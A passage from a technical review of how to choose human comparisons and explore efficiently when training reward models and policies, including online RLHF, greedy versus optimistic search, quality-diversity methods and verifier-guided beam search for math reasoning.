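|---|---|---|
| At random | 11.8 | 15 |
| Most informative about the whole reward | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| IDRL | 2.4 | 2.2 |
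| IDRL, with candidate policies updated only once | 7.6 | 12 |

Choosing comparisons to learn the whole reward worked no better than choosing them at random. IDRL found much better policies, although its reward model was not always more accurate overall. It took about 40 hours of computing time, compared with two or three for the simpler methods.

The corridor task suits this approach unusually well, since much of the corridor is irrelevant to the final policy. In a driving simulator, IDRL was only slightly better than learning the whole reward. Across eight standard robot tasks with 1,400 comparisons each, it learned faster on average but did worse than random questions on a few. Lindner and colleagues warn that a reward model trained to settle one choice may generalise poorly to other environments. A chatbot's reward model has to score responses to prompts nobody has seen yet, so it is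 harder to identify which questions researchers can safely skip.

Another way to concentrate on the leading policies is to sample them at random. *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) draws two reward functions, each paired with a model of how the environment responds to actions, according to how probable they are given the evidence so far. It finds the best policy for each pair and has a judge compare the two policies. A policy's chance of being drawn therefore equals its estimated probability of being the best. The two policies differ a lot when uncertainty is high and become more alike as evidence accumulates.

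*Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) adapted the method to the case where only the final policy matters. Its algorithm, PSPL, starts from a set of old comparisons and accounts for the rater's competence, meaning how consistently raters follow their own opinion and how close that opinion is to the true reward. In simulations, old comparisons from better raters led to lower regret, and PSPL beat the 2019 method.

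The accompanying theorem bounds the final policy's regret by a quantity that shrinks as 1/√M, where M is the number of new comparisons. The bound also contains a factor that depends on the old comparisons. If the rater is nearly perfect, 100 old comparisons make this factor smaller than one in ten billion, no matter how many situations the agent can encounter. That is hard to believe for a large problem, so the simulations are better evidence than the theorem.

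### Ten heads and a fixed language model

*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) compared rules of both kinds on a language model. For each prompt, Google's Gemini Nano generated 100 responses, and a rule selected two of them for comparison. A larger reward model, built on Gemini Pro, judged which was better. The learned reward model had ten small output networks, or heads, whose disagreement represented its epistemic uncertainty. Gemini Nano stayed fixed throughout. To measure progress, the researchers used the learned reward model to pick the best of 100 Gemini Nano responses and recorded how often the larger reward model preferred that pick to an ordinary Gemini Nano response.

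The simplest rule picked two responses at random. The second favoured responses with high scores, without accounting for uncertainty. The third, called infomax, picked the pair on which the heads' predictions varied most. The fourth, double Thompson sampling, picked a head at random and took the response that head scored highest, then repeated this until it found a different second response.

Double Thompson sampling did best. It needed about a tenth as many comparisons to match the level random pairs reached with 30,000. Infomax did very well at first but later fell far behind. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that it keeps choosing comparisons that give information about rewards even when that information does not help find the best responses.

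The three candidates show how similar these rules can be. Here infomax uses the variance, due to uncertainty about the rewards, in σ(r₁ − r₂), the predicted probability that the first response beats the second.

| Pair | Expected utility of selection | Variance of the predicted preference | Chance of selection by double Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1.51 | 0.044 | 36% |
| A and C | 1.46 | 0.077 | 21% |
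| B and C | 1.69 | 0.089 | 43% |

All three favour comparing B with C. If there are also two poor candidates, D and E, each with a mean of −3 and a standard deviation of 2, the variance for that pair is about 0.13, the highest of all, so infomax would use the next label to compare them. But D and E each have less than a 2% chance of exceeding B's mean, so double Thompson sampling would almost never choose that pair. The expected utility of selection for it is −1.87.

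### Efficient exploration at scale

The largest reported gain comes from *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind project that includes several of the same researchers. The team trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma language model on up to 200,000 prompts, with one comparison per prompt. This time the policy changed as it learned, and so did the responses available for comparison.

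The reward model has one main head, which supplies the scores for training the policy, and 100 others, which serve only to measure uncertainty. Each of the 100 combines a trained network with a fixed random network. The random networks give the heads different initial predictions, and these differences persist until training on comparisons corrects them. All the heads share the same large network, so together they add less than 5% to the number of parameters.

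For each prompt, the current policy generates 16 responses, which make 120 possible pairs. Each of the 100 heads predicts the probability that one response in a pair would beat the other. The infomax rule again selects the pair with the largest variance among these predictions, which goes to the judge. Variance is high when the predictions are split between 10% and 90%, and the judge's answer will then show which heads were wrong. If every head predicts 50%, the variance is zero, even though the judge's answer is expected to be a coin toss.

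One prompt in the paper asks whether a remark about water-rich foods is positive or negative. The pair of responses with the least variance is "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", so a judge who compares them can only express a preference for one wording over the other. The pair with the most variance is "positive" and "Neutral".

After every batch of 64 comparisons, the system updates the reward model and then the policy. For a response y paired with another response y′, it changes the policy's parameters in the direction

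(p − ½ + ε) · (gradient of log π(y|x)) − β · (gradient of the KL divergence from the anchor)

Here p is the main head's estimate of the chance that y beats y′. The anchor is a moving average of the policy's recent parameters, so it follows the policy. The penalty therefore slows changes to the policy but, unlike a penalty for leaving the base policy, does not limit how far the policy can eventually move from the base policy.

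Asghari and colleagues call the small positive number ε an affirmative nudge. Suppose the reward model gives y an 80% chance of winning. Without the nudge, y gets a weight of +0.3 and y′ a weight of −0.3. With an illustrative ε of 0.05, the weights become +0.35 and −0.25. In their experiments, the win rate without the nudge rose for a while and then collapsed. Stopping early or lowering the learning rate avoided the collapse but gave worse results than the nudge.

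The paper does not explain why such a small change matters so much. One plausible reason is that it counteracts a weakness Rafailov and colleagues found in DPO, where training can move probability to text that no judge has seen. The change makes training lower the probability of rejected responses slightly less strongly than it raises that of preferred ones, and when two responses are equally good, it raises the probability of both.

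The system also gets several policy updates out of each label. It uses the pair that the judge compared, a second pair made up of the highest- and lowest-scoring of the 16 responses, and two pairs for each of 64 other prompts that no judge sees. None of these updates includes a bonus for uncertainty. The 100 heads affect only which pair the judge compares.

Asghari and colleagues compared four training methods, tuning each one separately.

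| Method | Who writes the responses for judging | When the policy changes | Which pair the judge sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | The base policy | Once all labels are in | Random |
| Periodic | The latest retrained policy | After every 25,600 labels, with retraining from scratch | Random |
| Online | The current policy | After every 64 labels | Random two of 16 |
| Information-directed | The current policy | After every 64 labels | The pair of 16 with the largest variance |

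Information-directed training needed fewer than 20,000 labels to reach the win rate that offline training reached with 200,000. The win rate is the average probability, over 1,000 new prompts, that the judge prefers the trained model's response to the base policy's. Earlier work on active exploration for language models had reported reducing the number of labels needed by a factor of two to five.

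The measured tenfold saving in labels comes from the whole system. Information-directed training differs from offline training in its constant updates and its nudge, as well as in how it chooses pairs. The online method also has the constant updates and the nudge, so comparing against it isolates the effect of choosing pairs by variance. Choosing pairs this way improved on the online method too, but the paper expresses only the combined gain as a ratio of labels.

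The abstract also mentions a 1,000-fold gain, which is an extrapolation. Asghari and colleagues fitted the curve

win rate = 1 − ½ · (M/a)^(−b)

to each method, with separate constants a and b, and extended both curves. They predict that a million labels with information-directed training would match a billion with offline training. The offline experiments stop at about 200,000 labels, so this extends the offline curve by a factor of 5,000.

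The prediction is sensitive to the exponents. For the gain to grow from 10 times at 20,000 labels to 1,000 times at a million, b must be about 2.2 times as large for information-directed training as for offline training. If the true ratio were 1.8, the gain at a million labels would be about 230 times. Both curves also assume that the win rate eventually approaches 100%. If offline training levelled off below that, it might never match information-directed training with any number of labels, and a ratio of labels would be meaningless.

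A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices supplied all the labels and also judged the results. The experiment therefore measures how quickly each method learns this model's preferences. If the model overrates some style of answer, a faster learner will adopt that style sooner and score higher for it. The simulated choices also follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, as the learning algorithm assumes, while people's choices do not. The experiment did not use human judges, so the tenfold figure may or may not shrink with them.

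The 2026 system is also in tension with the earlier result, because it uses the rule that fell behind in 2024. The later paper does not compare that rule with double Thompson sampling. One likely explanation is that the policy now improves during training. In 2024, a fixed language model kept writing poor responses like D and E, and infomax kept selecting them. In 2026, a policy that had learned to avoid such responses would seldom include them among its 16, so the variance rule would choose among fairly good ones.

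### Questions the current policy cannot use

Several robotics studies found that asking about the clips on which reward models disagree most, as Christiano and colleagues did, was barely better than asking about random clips. *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows theoretically that choosing the most uncertain pairs can reduce the number of queries, but may do no better than random choice on harder problems.

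Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) offer an explanation in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. In their example, an agent has to cross a square to reach a goal, and a reward model learns from comparisons of short stretches of its movement. When the researchers plotted the stretches chosen for comparison, they found that both the disagreement rule and random selection often chose ones from parts of the square that the current policy no longer visited. The answers may have made the reward model more accurate overall, but they gave the agent little help with its next step.

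They propose asking only about recent behaviour. The system keeps the latest few trajectories, usually ten, and picks pairs from them at random, using a single reward model and no estimate of uncertainty. It also trains the policy more heavily on recent experience and cuts each labelled clip into shorter ones to get more training data. On six locomotion tasks and three manipulation tasks, with a script judging the pairs, the system outperformed two established methods that used the disagreement rule. When the researchers added the system's parts one at a time, asking about recent behaviour helped by itself, but the full gain also required training more heavily on recent experience.

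Hu and colleagues then tested whether making some queries exploratory would help. They drew 20% or 50% of the queries from the agent's entire history instead of its recent behaviour, and performance fell. This is good evidence against using labels on old behaviour. It is weaker evidence about exploration in general, because these queries sampled past behaviour at random, much of it worse than what the agent was already doing, and none targeted behaviour that might be better.

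The finding also does not count against the system of Asghari and colleagues. Its variance rule selects only from responses that the current policy has just generated, which is within the limits that Hu and colleagues recommend. The two results conflict only if a developer applies a rule like infomax to a large store of old responses.

Asking the judge only about current behaviour means it never sees a promising alternative that the policy has stopped trying. A natural compromise is to ask about behaviour slightly beyond what the policy does now. Lindner and colleagues tested something similar on their eight robot tasks. One version of their system could use only clips from its current best policy. The other could also use clips from three alternative policies that were plausibly the best, given its uncertainty about the reward. The wider choice usually helped, though the narrower version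 did better on one task.

*SENIOR* (2025) selects pairs of clips whose movements are different enough to compare easily, and it also changes the behaviour that generates the clips. It brings back an exploration bonus in the robot's objective, but directs the bonus towards regions similar to those judges have preferred.

A rule for choosing questions can only choose among the responses it receives. If the policy writes something like C once in 100 attempts, the 16 responses to a given prompt have a 15% chance of including at least one. At once in 1,000 attempts, the chance is 1.6%. The variance rule may single out C as soon as it appears, but it doesn't make the policy write C more often.

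## Following the current best estimate without special exploration

Some researchers argue that a search needs neither a bonus nor a penalty for uncertainty. In this approach, called greedy search, the developer fits a reward model, trains a policy to maximise its scores under a KL penalty, samples from the policy, has judges compare the samples, refits the reward model and repeats. Plain online DPO, the baseline in most tests of optimistic bonuses, is a version of greedy search.

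Greedy search does not always choose the top candidate, because the KL penalty keeps the policy random. If the base policy makes A, B and C equally likely and β = 1, greedy search produces B most often but still produces C 23% of the time. If judges liked C so much that its estimate rose to 3, its share would rise to 77%. With the original estimates and β = 0.1, greedy search produces C only about once in 460 responses. Whether it explores enough therefore depends on the strength of the penalty.

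### How far the policy can move

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, turned this observation into a theorem. They assume that all rewards, true and estimated, lie between 0 and 1. The optimised policy is π_base · exp(r̂/β) / Z, where exp(r̂/β) lies between 1 and exp(1/β). Z is an average of such numbers, so it lies in the same range. For every response, therefore,

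exp(−1/β) ≤ π(y|x) / π_base(y|x) ≤ exp(1/β)

With β = 1, the policy must make each response between 0.37 and 2.7 times as likely as the base policy does. The best policy for the true reward obeys the same limits, so every policy in the search sometimes produces the responses that the best policy produces often. In a bandit problem with no KL penalty, the learner can stop trying an option altogether, and optimistic bonuses exist to prevent that.

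The algorithm starts with the base policy. In each round, the current policy and the base policy each generate a response to the same prompt, and a judge compares the two. The developer then refits the reward model to all the comparisons so far and reweights the base policy by exp(r̂/β) to get the next policy.

Much of the exploration comes from the response from the base policy. In the A, B, C example, that response is C a third of the time, whatever the value of β. This doesn't help explore responses that the base policy rarely produces.

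### Why the total regret grows slowly

Wu and colleagues measure KL-regularised regret. They score each policy by its average true reward minus β times its KL divergence from the base policy, and compare it with π*, the policy that scores highest on this measure. As *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, the shortfall of a policy π is exactly β · KL(π ‖ π*). When the reward model's errors are small, this is about

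(variance of the errors) / (2β)

so halving the errors cuts the loss to a quarter.

A learner can lose more in an ordinary bandit problem. Suppose two options differ by 0.01 in reward and the learner has 10,000 rounds. The feedback is too noisy to show reliably which option is better, so the learner picks the worse one about half the time and loses about 50 in total reward. In general, M rounds are too few to detect a difference of about 1/√M, so the learner loses on the order of √M. No method can avoid this loss in the worst case.

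If we add a KL penalty with β = 1 and the base policy makes the two options equally likely, the best policy chooses the better option only 50.25% of the time. A learner that chooses each option half the time falls short of that policy by 0.0000125 per round, or 0.125 over all 10,000 rounds.

*When Greedy Sampling Explores* (Wang, Hong and Wang, 2026) gives a later version of the full proof that is the easiest to follow. It first shows that the regret in any round is at most 1/β times the reward model's mean squared error, averaged over the responses of some policy that obeys the limits above. After t rounds, the mean squared error on responses sampled during the search is of order 1/t, ignoring logarithmic factors. Any two policies within the limits assign a response probabilities that differ by a factor of at most exp(2/β), so the error in the regret bound is at most exp(2/β) times as large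 as the error on the sampled responses. Ignoring the same logarithmic factors, regret per round therefore shrinks like 1/t, and the total over M rounds grows like 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/M, which is roughly log M.

For judges who follow the Bradley–Terry model, Wu and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ

total regret ≤ 4 · (1/β) · e^(2/β + 1) · d · (L + log(M/δ))

L is the logarithm of the number of reward functions under consideration. The eluder dimension, d, measures how often a new pair of responses can still expose a disagreement between reward functions that agreed on all earlier pairs. For a flexible reward model, d can be very large. Wang and colleagues showed that the same algorithm has a bound with log M in place of d.

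Both papers also cover judges whose preferences form cycles, which no reward function can describe. The target is then the policy that does best against its strongest opponent, with a KL penalty on both policies. The original proof for this case has a factor of exp(9/β), which is about 66 million when 1/β is 2. Wang and colleagues reduced this factor to exp(1/β), about 7 for the same β, in a bound that still depends on d.

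Wu and colleagues simulated problems with six responses and rewards that were linear in a set of features. With β = 1, greedy search and two strengths of optimism accumulated regret at similar rates. Greedy search ended with slightly more regret, as they expected from its worse constant. It also converged when they set 1/β to 2 and 3. These penalties are fairly strong, and a search is unlikely to overlook any of only six responses, so the simulations illustrate the theorem under conditions where it is most likely to hold.

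### Getting only the top response right

A developer may not care whether the policy gives every response exactly the right probability. Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, considers only the response that the reward model ranks highest. The top-response regret, which Kang calls temperature-zero regret, is

the average over prompts of (true reward of the best response − true reward of the top-ranked response)

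Suppose the true rewards of A, B and C are 1.0, 1.2 and 0.6, and the model's estimates are 0.9, 1.3 and 0.2. The model ranks B first, so the top-response regret is zero. The policy still produces B too often and C too rarely, so its KL-regularised regret is 0.017 with β = 1.

Kang proves that when greedy search runs online, its total top-response regret stays below a fixed number however long the search runs. Kang also proves that in the offline setting, where all comparisons are drawn from the base policy, the expected top-response regret falls exponentially with the number of comparisons, M. Cutting this regret tenfold therefore takes a fixed number of extra comparisons, whereas the guarantee for KL-regularised regret requires ten times as many comparisons in total for the same reduction.

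The results need two main conditions. The reward functions that the developer considers must include the true one, and the best response to each prompt must beat every other response the base policy can write by at least a fixed gap Δ. A reward function with the wrong top response then predicts judges' choices measurably worse than the true one does. The chance that it still fits the data better than the true one shrinks exponentially with the number of comparisons, so the sum of these chances over all rounds is finite.

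Kang's simulations also use six responses and linear rewards. Online, the top-response regret fell nearly to zero well before the 100th comparison, for 1/β of 1, 2 and 3. Offline, an exponential curve explained 87.5% of the variation in the logarithm of the regret between 100 and 1,000 comparisons, and a curve in 1/M explained 65.6%. But the problem was easy. Kang's program tried problems until it found one where the gap between the best response and the runner-up was at least 0.2 on every prompt, and it accepted the 47th. The average gap was 1.9, large enough for a judge to prefer the best response 87% of the time.

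### How restrictive the gap is

The gap condition is much stronger than it looks because it applies to every reward function under consideration, including the false ones. A neural network's scores change smoothly with its weights. If one setting of the weights ranks B first and another ranks C first, the top two responses must tie somewhere on any smooth path between them, which violates the condition. A connected family of networks can therefore satisfy the condition only if all its members already agree on the best response, which leaves nothing to learn. The condition suits a finite list of distinct reward functions much better. Kang acknowledges that the simulation doesn't meet the condition either, because the fitted family includes a function that scores all responses equally.

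Even the true reward is unlikely to have a gap when the responses are texts, because changing a comma in the best answer usually gives another that is almost as good. Kang argues in defence that the theory concerns choices people can tell apart, and picking the slightly worse of two nearly tied answers does lose little reward. Without a gap, essentially the same argument still shows that the chance of losing more than a chosen amount, say 0.1, falls exponentially with M, at a rate that depends on the amount. But total regret is no longer guaranteed to stay bounded, because small errors can keep adding up.

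### How large the constants are

The bound in Wu and colleagues' paper has a factor of exp(1/β) in the main text but exp(2/β) in the appendix proof. Kang's online bound also depends on β, and grows at least as fast as exp(8/β) with pairs of responses and rewards between 0 and 1.

| 1/β | exp(1/β) | exp(2/β) | exp(8/β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 7.4 | 3,000 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 55 | 8.9 million |
| 10 | 22,000 | 485 million | 5.5 × 10³⁴ |

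When 1/β is 10, Wu and colleagues' bound exceeds the largest possible regret until the search has used tens of billions of comparisons. Kang's total is finite but far too large to be useful in practice. If rewards range over R points instead of one, R/β replaces 1/β. The 95% ranges for A, B and C together run from −2.6 to 3.8, a span of 6.4 points, so even β = 1 would correspond to 1/β = 6.4 in the table.

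Wu and colleagues say they do not know whether the exponential factor is fundamental. The two-response example by Xie and colleagues shows that plain online DPO cannot avoid some exponential growth. Drawing one response from the base policy would probably not help much in that example, because the base policy almost never produces the better response. But with β = 0.1, the example rules out success only for the first comparison or so. As far as the theory shows, greedy search could need anywhere from about one comparison to tens of billions.

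The bounds also give no credit for searching online. Wu and colleagues prove a separate theorem for comparisons collected once, in advance. If the base policy wrote all the responses, the number of comparisons needed to bring the regret below ε is

M = 6 · (1/β) · e^(2/β + 1) · (L + log(1/δ)) / ε

The exponential factor is the same as in the online theorem, and d is absent. Kang's offline bound also lacks the exp(8/β) factor, which enters the online bound because the policy moves away from the base policy. Both papers' guarantees depend on the base policy's randomness. Neither paper proves that greedy search finds good responses faster than sampling from the base policy.

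### Measuring against a policy near the base policy

A search can have low KL-regularised regret and still produce a poor policy. In the earlier example of a base policy that writes the better of two responses 10% of the time, the best policy for β = 1 writes it 23% of the time. A search that learns this policy perfectly has zero regret and still gives the worse response 77% of the time. In the 10,000-round example, the learner with a KL-regularised regret of only 0.125 loses 50 points of reward compared with always choosing the better option, and the policy that regret is measured against loses 49.75. Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026) warn in *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* that logarithmic regret under the penalty need not mean good performance in the ordinary sense.

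The two kinds of regret are linked. For any rival policy π′,

ordinary regret against π′ ≤ KL-regularised regret + M · β · KL(π′ ‖ π_base)

*Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (2026) applies a conversion of this kind to Wu and colleagues' result. The last term grows in proportion to M unless the developer lowers β, but lowering β makes exp(2/β) grow very quickly. To keep exp(2/β) below M, the developer must keep β above 2/log M. The guaranteed average loss per round then falls about as fast as 1/log M, so going from 10,000 comparisons to 100 million only halves it.

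KL-regularised regret is a suitable measure for developers who want to stay near the base policy for its own sake, but a poor one for developers who use the penalty only to keep training stable and would prefer the highest true reward.

### When no reward function in the family is right

Both theorems assume that the fitted family contains the true reward. Suppose judges like medium-length answers best, but the reward model can only multiply length by a constant. Depending on the constant's sign, it ranks either the longest or the shortest answer first, never a medium one, so collecting more comparisons does not shrink its top-response regret. An optimistic bonus would not fix this either, because no amount of data would let this model represent the judges' preference.

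Kang's measure is especially sensitive to the assumption that the reward model can become exactly right. The top-ranked response is the highest-scoring one the base policy could write, which best-of-N would return if N were unlimited. Gao and colleagues found that increasing N far enough lowered the true reward, an outcome that Kang's theorem excludes by assumption. With a real reward model, the KL-penalised policy may well be safer to deploy than its own top-ranked response, even though its KL-regularised regret takes longer to shrink.

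### What optimism can still offer

Greedy search has a strong practical case. It needs no estimate of uncertainty, and in the language-model experiments described earlier, plain online training produced most of the improvement. Advocates of optimistic exploration can reply that its guarantees degrade much less than those of greedy search when the penalty is weak.

Ji and colleagues bounded the best achievable regret in a simple setting with n possible responses, where the learner sees a noisy numerical reward for each response it tries. Over M rounds, an optimistic method's regret grows like (n/β) · log² M, and no method can improve on (n/β) · log M in the worst case. Both bounds are linear in 1/β, with no exponential factor. They hold when 1/β is below √(M/n), which requires more than 10,000 rounds with 100 responses and 1/β = 10. Under a weaker penalty, every method's worst-case regret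 is at least of order √(nM), as in an ordinary bandit problem, and the optimistic method achieves this up to logarithmic factors.

The linear factor also helps with ordinary regret because it allows β to shrink roughly like 1/√M, so the guaranteed average loss falls at about the same rate. Going from 10,000 comparisons to 100 million cuts that guaranteed loss about a hundredfold, while for greedy search it only halves. XPO's bound also has no factor that grows rapidly as β shrinks, though the bound does grow exponentially with the range of the rewards.

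Wang and colleagues compared the two approaches directly. In theory, the greedy bound is lower when exp(2/β) · log M is smaller than d. With M = 100,000 rounds, d must exceed about 630 when 1/β = 2, which is plausible for a flexible reward model, but must exceed 5 billion when 1/β = 10.

They also ran both methods for 5,000 rounds on a problem with three prompts, three responses and five candidate reward functions, varying 1/β from 0.5 to 2,000. Greedy search had much lower regret under strong and moderate penalties. Optimism had lower regret under weak penalties, where greedy search could get stuck on a poor response. Greedy search did better relative to optimism than in Wu and colleagues' simulations, where optimism did slightly better at β = 1. The two tests used different bonuses, and one used numerical rewards as feedback while the other used comparisons, so they do not show how large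 a bonus is worth using.

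## Keeping low-scored candidates in the search

Greedy search neglects candidates with low scores, and optimistic search neglects those whose low scores look reliable. Suppose we add a candidate F to A, B and C, with a mean score of −1 and a standard deviation of 0.1. On those figures, F has almost no chance of being the best, so no bonus for uncertainty would get it sent to a judge. But if every reward model in an ensemble has the same error, F could be excellent and still get consistently low scores. Some researchers therefore deliberately spread a search across different kinds of behaviour, regardless of the scores and stated uncertainties.

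### Searching for novelty

The idea comes from evolutionary computation, in which a program copies candidate solutions, alters the copies at random and selects among them over many generations. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, argue that many objectives are deceptive, meaning that a search gets stuck by following them. They compare this to a Chinese finger trap, which you can't escape by pulling your fingers apart. You have to start by pushing them together, which would lower your score if the objective were to separate them.

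Their alternative, novelty search, ignores the objective. It rewards each candidate x for

novelty(x) = average distance from x to its k nearest neighbours

A candidate's neighbours come from the current population and from an archive of earlier candidates that were novel when they appeared. Distance is the difference in behaviour between candidates. The search uses the objective only as a stopping criterion.

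Lehman and Stanley tested this on simulated robots in two mazes with dead ends close to the goal. One search rewarded robots for finishing near the goal, another for finishing far from where other robots had finished, and a third selected robots at random. All three used the same evolutionary algorithm, with 40 runs each.

| Reward | Medium maze solved | Average evaluations needed | Hard maze solved |
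|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 | 56,334 | 3 of 40 |
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 18,274 | 39 of 40 |
| None (random selection) | 21 of 40 | not given | 4 of 40 |

In the hard maze, following the objective was no better than selecting at random. The researchers designed that maze to be deceptive, so the result shows how badly a search can do when its score is misleading, but it is little evidence of how often reward models mislead in this way. Novelty search also had two advantages that a search over texts lacks. It measured a robot's behaviour only by its final position, so the number of new places to finish was limited, and one of them was the goal. A simple check could also recognise success, whereas a language-model search has no such check for whether a strange new response is excellent.

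### MAP-Elites

Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, bring the score back but restrict what it decides. The user of their algorithm, MAP-Elites, chooses a score and a few features. For robot designs, the score might be speed and the features height and weight. Dividing each feature into ranges produces a grid of cells, such as "tall and light". The algorithm then works as follows:

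1. Generate some random candidates, measure their scores and features, and keep the highest-scoring one in each cell.
2. Pick an occupied cell at random and make an altered copy of the candidate in it.
3. Measure the copy's score and features to find the cell it belongs to.
4. If that cell is empty, put the copy there. If not, keep whichever of the two scores higher and discard the other.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the budget runs out.

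The search uses the score only to choose between candidates in the same cell. If A, B and C are in three different cells, the search builds on each of them a third of the time, however low C's score is. If B and C share a cell, the search discards C as soon as it compares the two. Choosing the features that define the cells therefore matters as much as choosing the score.

In one experiment, Mouret and Clune evolved neural networks to detect patterns on an eight-pixel retina. Each cell of the grid covered a range of wiring cost and modularity. Over 20 runs, MAP-Elites filled more cells than a conventional evolutionary algorithm that selected only for performance. It also found better individual networks, probably because the retina problem is deceptive too. The ancestors of successful networks had often crossed several regions of the grid, which suggests that networks with mediocre scores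 led to better ones. The paper is a preliminary draft, and Mouret and Clune planned to redo the experiments.

Recent versions use a language model to write the altered copies. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search for the observations and reward code to give a learning agent. Its grid sorts candidates by the number of observations and the complexity of the reward code. A run evaluates only 30 candidates and typically fills 15 to 20 cells, so it usually keeps at least half of the candidates.

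### Learning what counts as different

Height and weight are easy to measure, but nobody has a list of features that captures how essays or pictures differ. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback*, learn the features from people. A judge sees three solutions and says whether the second or the third is more like the first. A network turns each solution into a few numbers, and training lowers the loss

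max(0, m + distance to the similar solution − distance to the dissimilar one)

The loss is zero once the dissimilar solution is farther away than the similar one by at least the margin m. The network's outputs then become the axes of a MAP-Elites grid. As the search finds better solutions, the system collects judgments on them, retrains the network and sorts the archive again.

The researchers first used a robot arm and a maze, where a script judged similarity from true positions. They could then count how many cells each method reached in a grid based on true positions.

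| Task | Measure of difference | True cells reached during the search | True cells covered by the final archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm | True position | 79.5% | 79.5% |
| Robot arm | Learned, with updates | 77.3% | 59.9% |
| Robot arm | Learned once, before the search | 62.7% | 34.1% |
| Maze | True position | 52.7% | 52.6% |
| Maze | Learned, with updates | 51.3% | 27.2% |
| Maze | Learned once, before the search | 37.9% | 24.4% |

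With updates, the learned measure guided the search almost as well as the true one, but it was much worse for choosing what to keep. In the maze, the final archive covered only about half of the positions the search had reached, because the learned measure assigned robots with different true positions to the same cell, which could hold only one.

Ding and colleagues also generated images with Stable Diffusion and compared the results with those of a best-of-N search. In a blind study with 50 people, 58% preferred the more varied set and 32% preferred the best-of-N set. An automatic measure of variety also rose, but it used DreamSim, the model that had supplied the similarity judgments for training, so the human study is better evidence.

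### Pruning partial solutions

Low scores matter more when a search builds a response step by step. In a beam search for mathematics problems, a language model writes many possible first steps, a learned scorer ranks them, and the search extends only the few ranked highest. It repeats this after every step. Pruning a partial solution based only on its score also eliminates every complete solution that begins with it.

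Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared beam search with repeated sampling, which generates complete solutions independently and prunes none of them. They used two 7-billion-parameter language models and two kinds of scorer, one that estimates the chance of reaching the right answer and one that judges whether each step is correct. They counted a problem as solved if any finished solution was right.

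When each method finished one solution, beam search led, in some tests by more than 20 percentage points. Repeated sampling overtook it at 4 samples in one case and by 16 samples in another. The table shows beam search's lead in percentage points on the MATH benchmark, whose problems range from level 1 (easiest) to level 5.

| Scorer | Finished solutions | Level 1 | Level 3 | Level 5 | Level 5, with none in training |
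|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of right answer | 1 | +11.6 | +21.3 | +7.0 | +1.2 |
| Chance of right answer | 32 | −3.1 | −15.6 | −23.9 | −32.8 |
| Correctness of steps | 1 | +8.5 | +12.1 | +2.5 | +5.0 |
| Correctness of steps | 32 | −11.6 | −42.5 | −37.8 | −39.1 |

To find the cause, Yu and colleagues had the language model complete each partial solution 4 or 16 times and counted that partial solution as valid if any completion reached the right answer. They examined searches that used the first scorer and kept 8 of 64 candidates at each step. In 77% to 89% of the failed searches, the scorer had at some step pruned every valid candidate.

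The comparison favours beam search in one way, because beam search wrote eight candidates for every one it kept and so used more computation per finished solution. It also favours repeated sampling, because counting any correct solution rewards variety, while a developer who has to return a single answer still needs some way to choose it.

### How errors compound

Suppose a scorer keeps at least one valid candidate 95% of the time at each step. After ten steps, the search still has a valid candidate with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so a 5% error rate per step makes the search fail on 40% of problems. A 2% error rate makes it fail on 18%, and a 10% error rate on 65%.

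Suppose a single unguided attempt at the same problems succeeds 10% of the time. Eight independent attempts include a success 57% of the time and nine 61%, so repeated sampling overtakes the search with the 5% error rate at the ninth attempt. This assumes the error rate stays the same as the beam gets wider. A wider beam usually lowers it, but Yu and colleagues still found a large gap between the scorer and perfect selection at a beam width of 16.

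Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, prove a general version for a search that keeps one candidate per step. The search's chance of staying on track is at most the average product of its chances of surviving each step. Generating more candidates helps only up to a point, because it also gives hopeless candidates more chances to score well by luck. The proof treats scoring errors as independent noise. If the scorer instead underrates an unusual method at every step, its errors are correlated. The search then loses fewer problems than the product suggests, but it drops that method entirely.

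Small errors can compound even without pruning. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which every sequence of the letters *a* and *b* is correct, but the scorer overrates partial texts that end in *a* by a factor of 1 + ε. With ε = 0.1, a search that samples each letter in proportion to its score picks *a* 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. The resulting distribution differs from the correct one by about 6% of the total probability over 10 letters, and by about 55% over 1,000 letters.

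### Trusting the scorer less

The simplest repair is to choose survivors at random with weights proportional to exp(score/T), as soft best-of-N does with responses. Yu and colleagues tried three values of T. With T = 10, a candidate that scores 1 is only about 11% more likely to be picked than one that scores 0. This nearly uniform sampling kept a valid candidate more often than taking the top eight, by 1.6 points on easy problems, 6.1 on MATH and 11.2 on difficulty levels missing from the training data. They tested only the selection steps, not complete searches. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) multiplies each response's probability by its score to the power α, a setting similar to T. If the scorer overrates a response by 20%, the error contributes a factor of 1.2 with α = 1 and 6.2 with α = 10.

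Joo and Klabjan keep candidates that score well but differ from one another. Their method chooses the set with the highest

(sum of scores) − B · √(sum of similarities over all pairs, including each candidate with itself)

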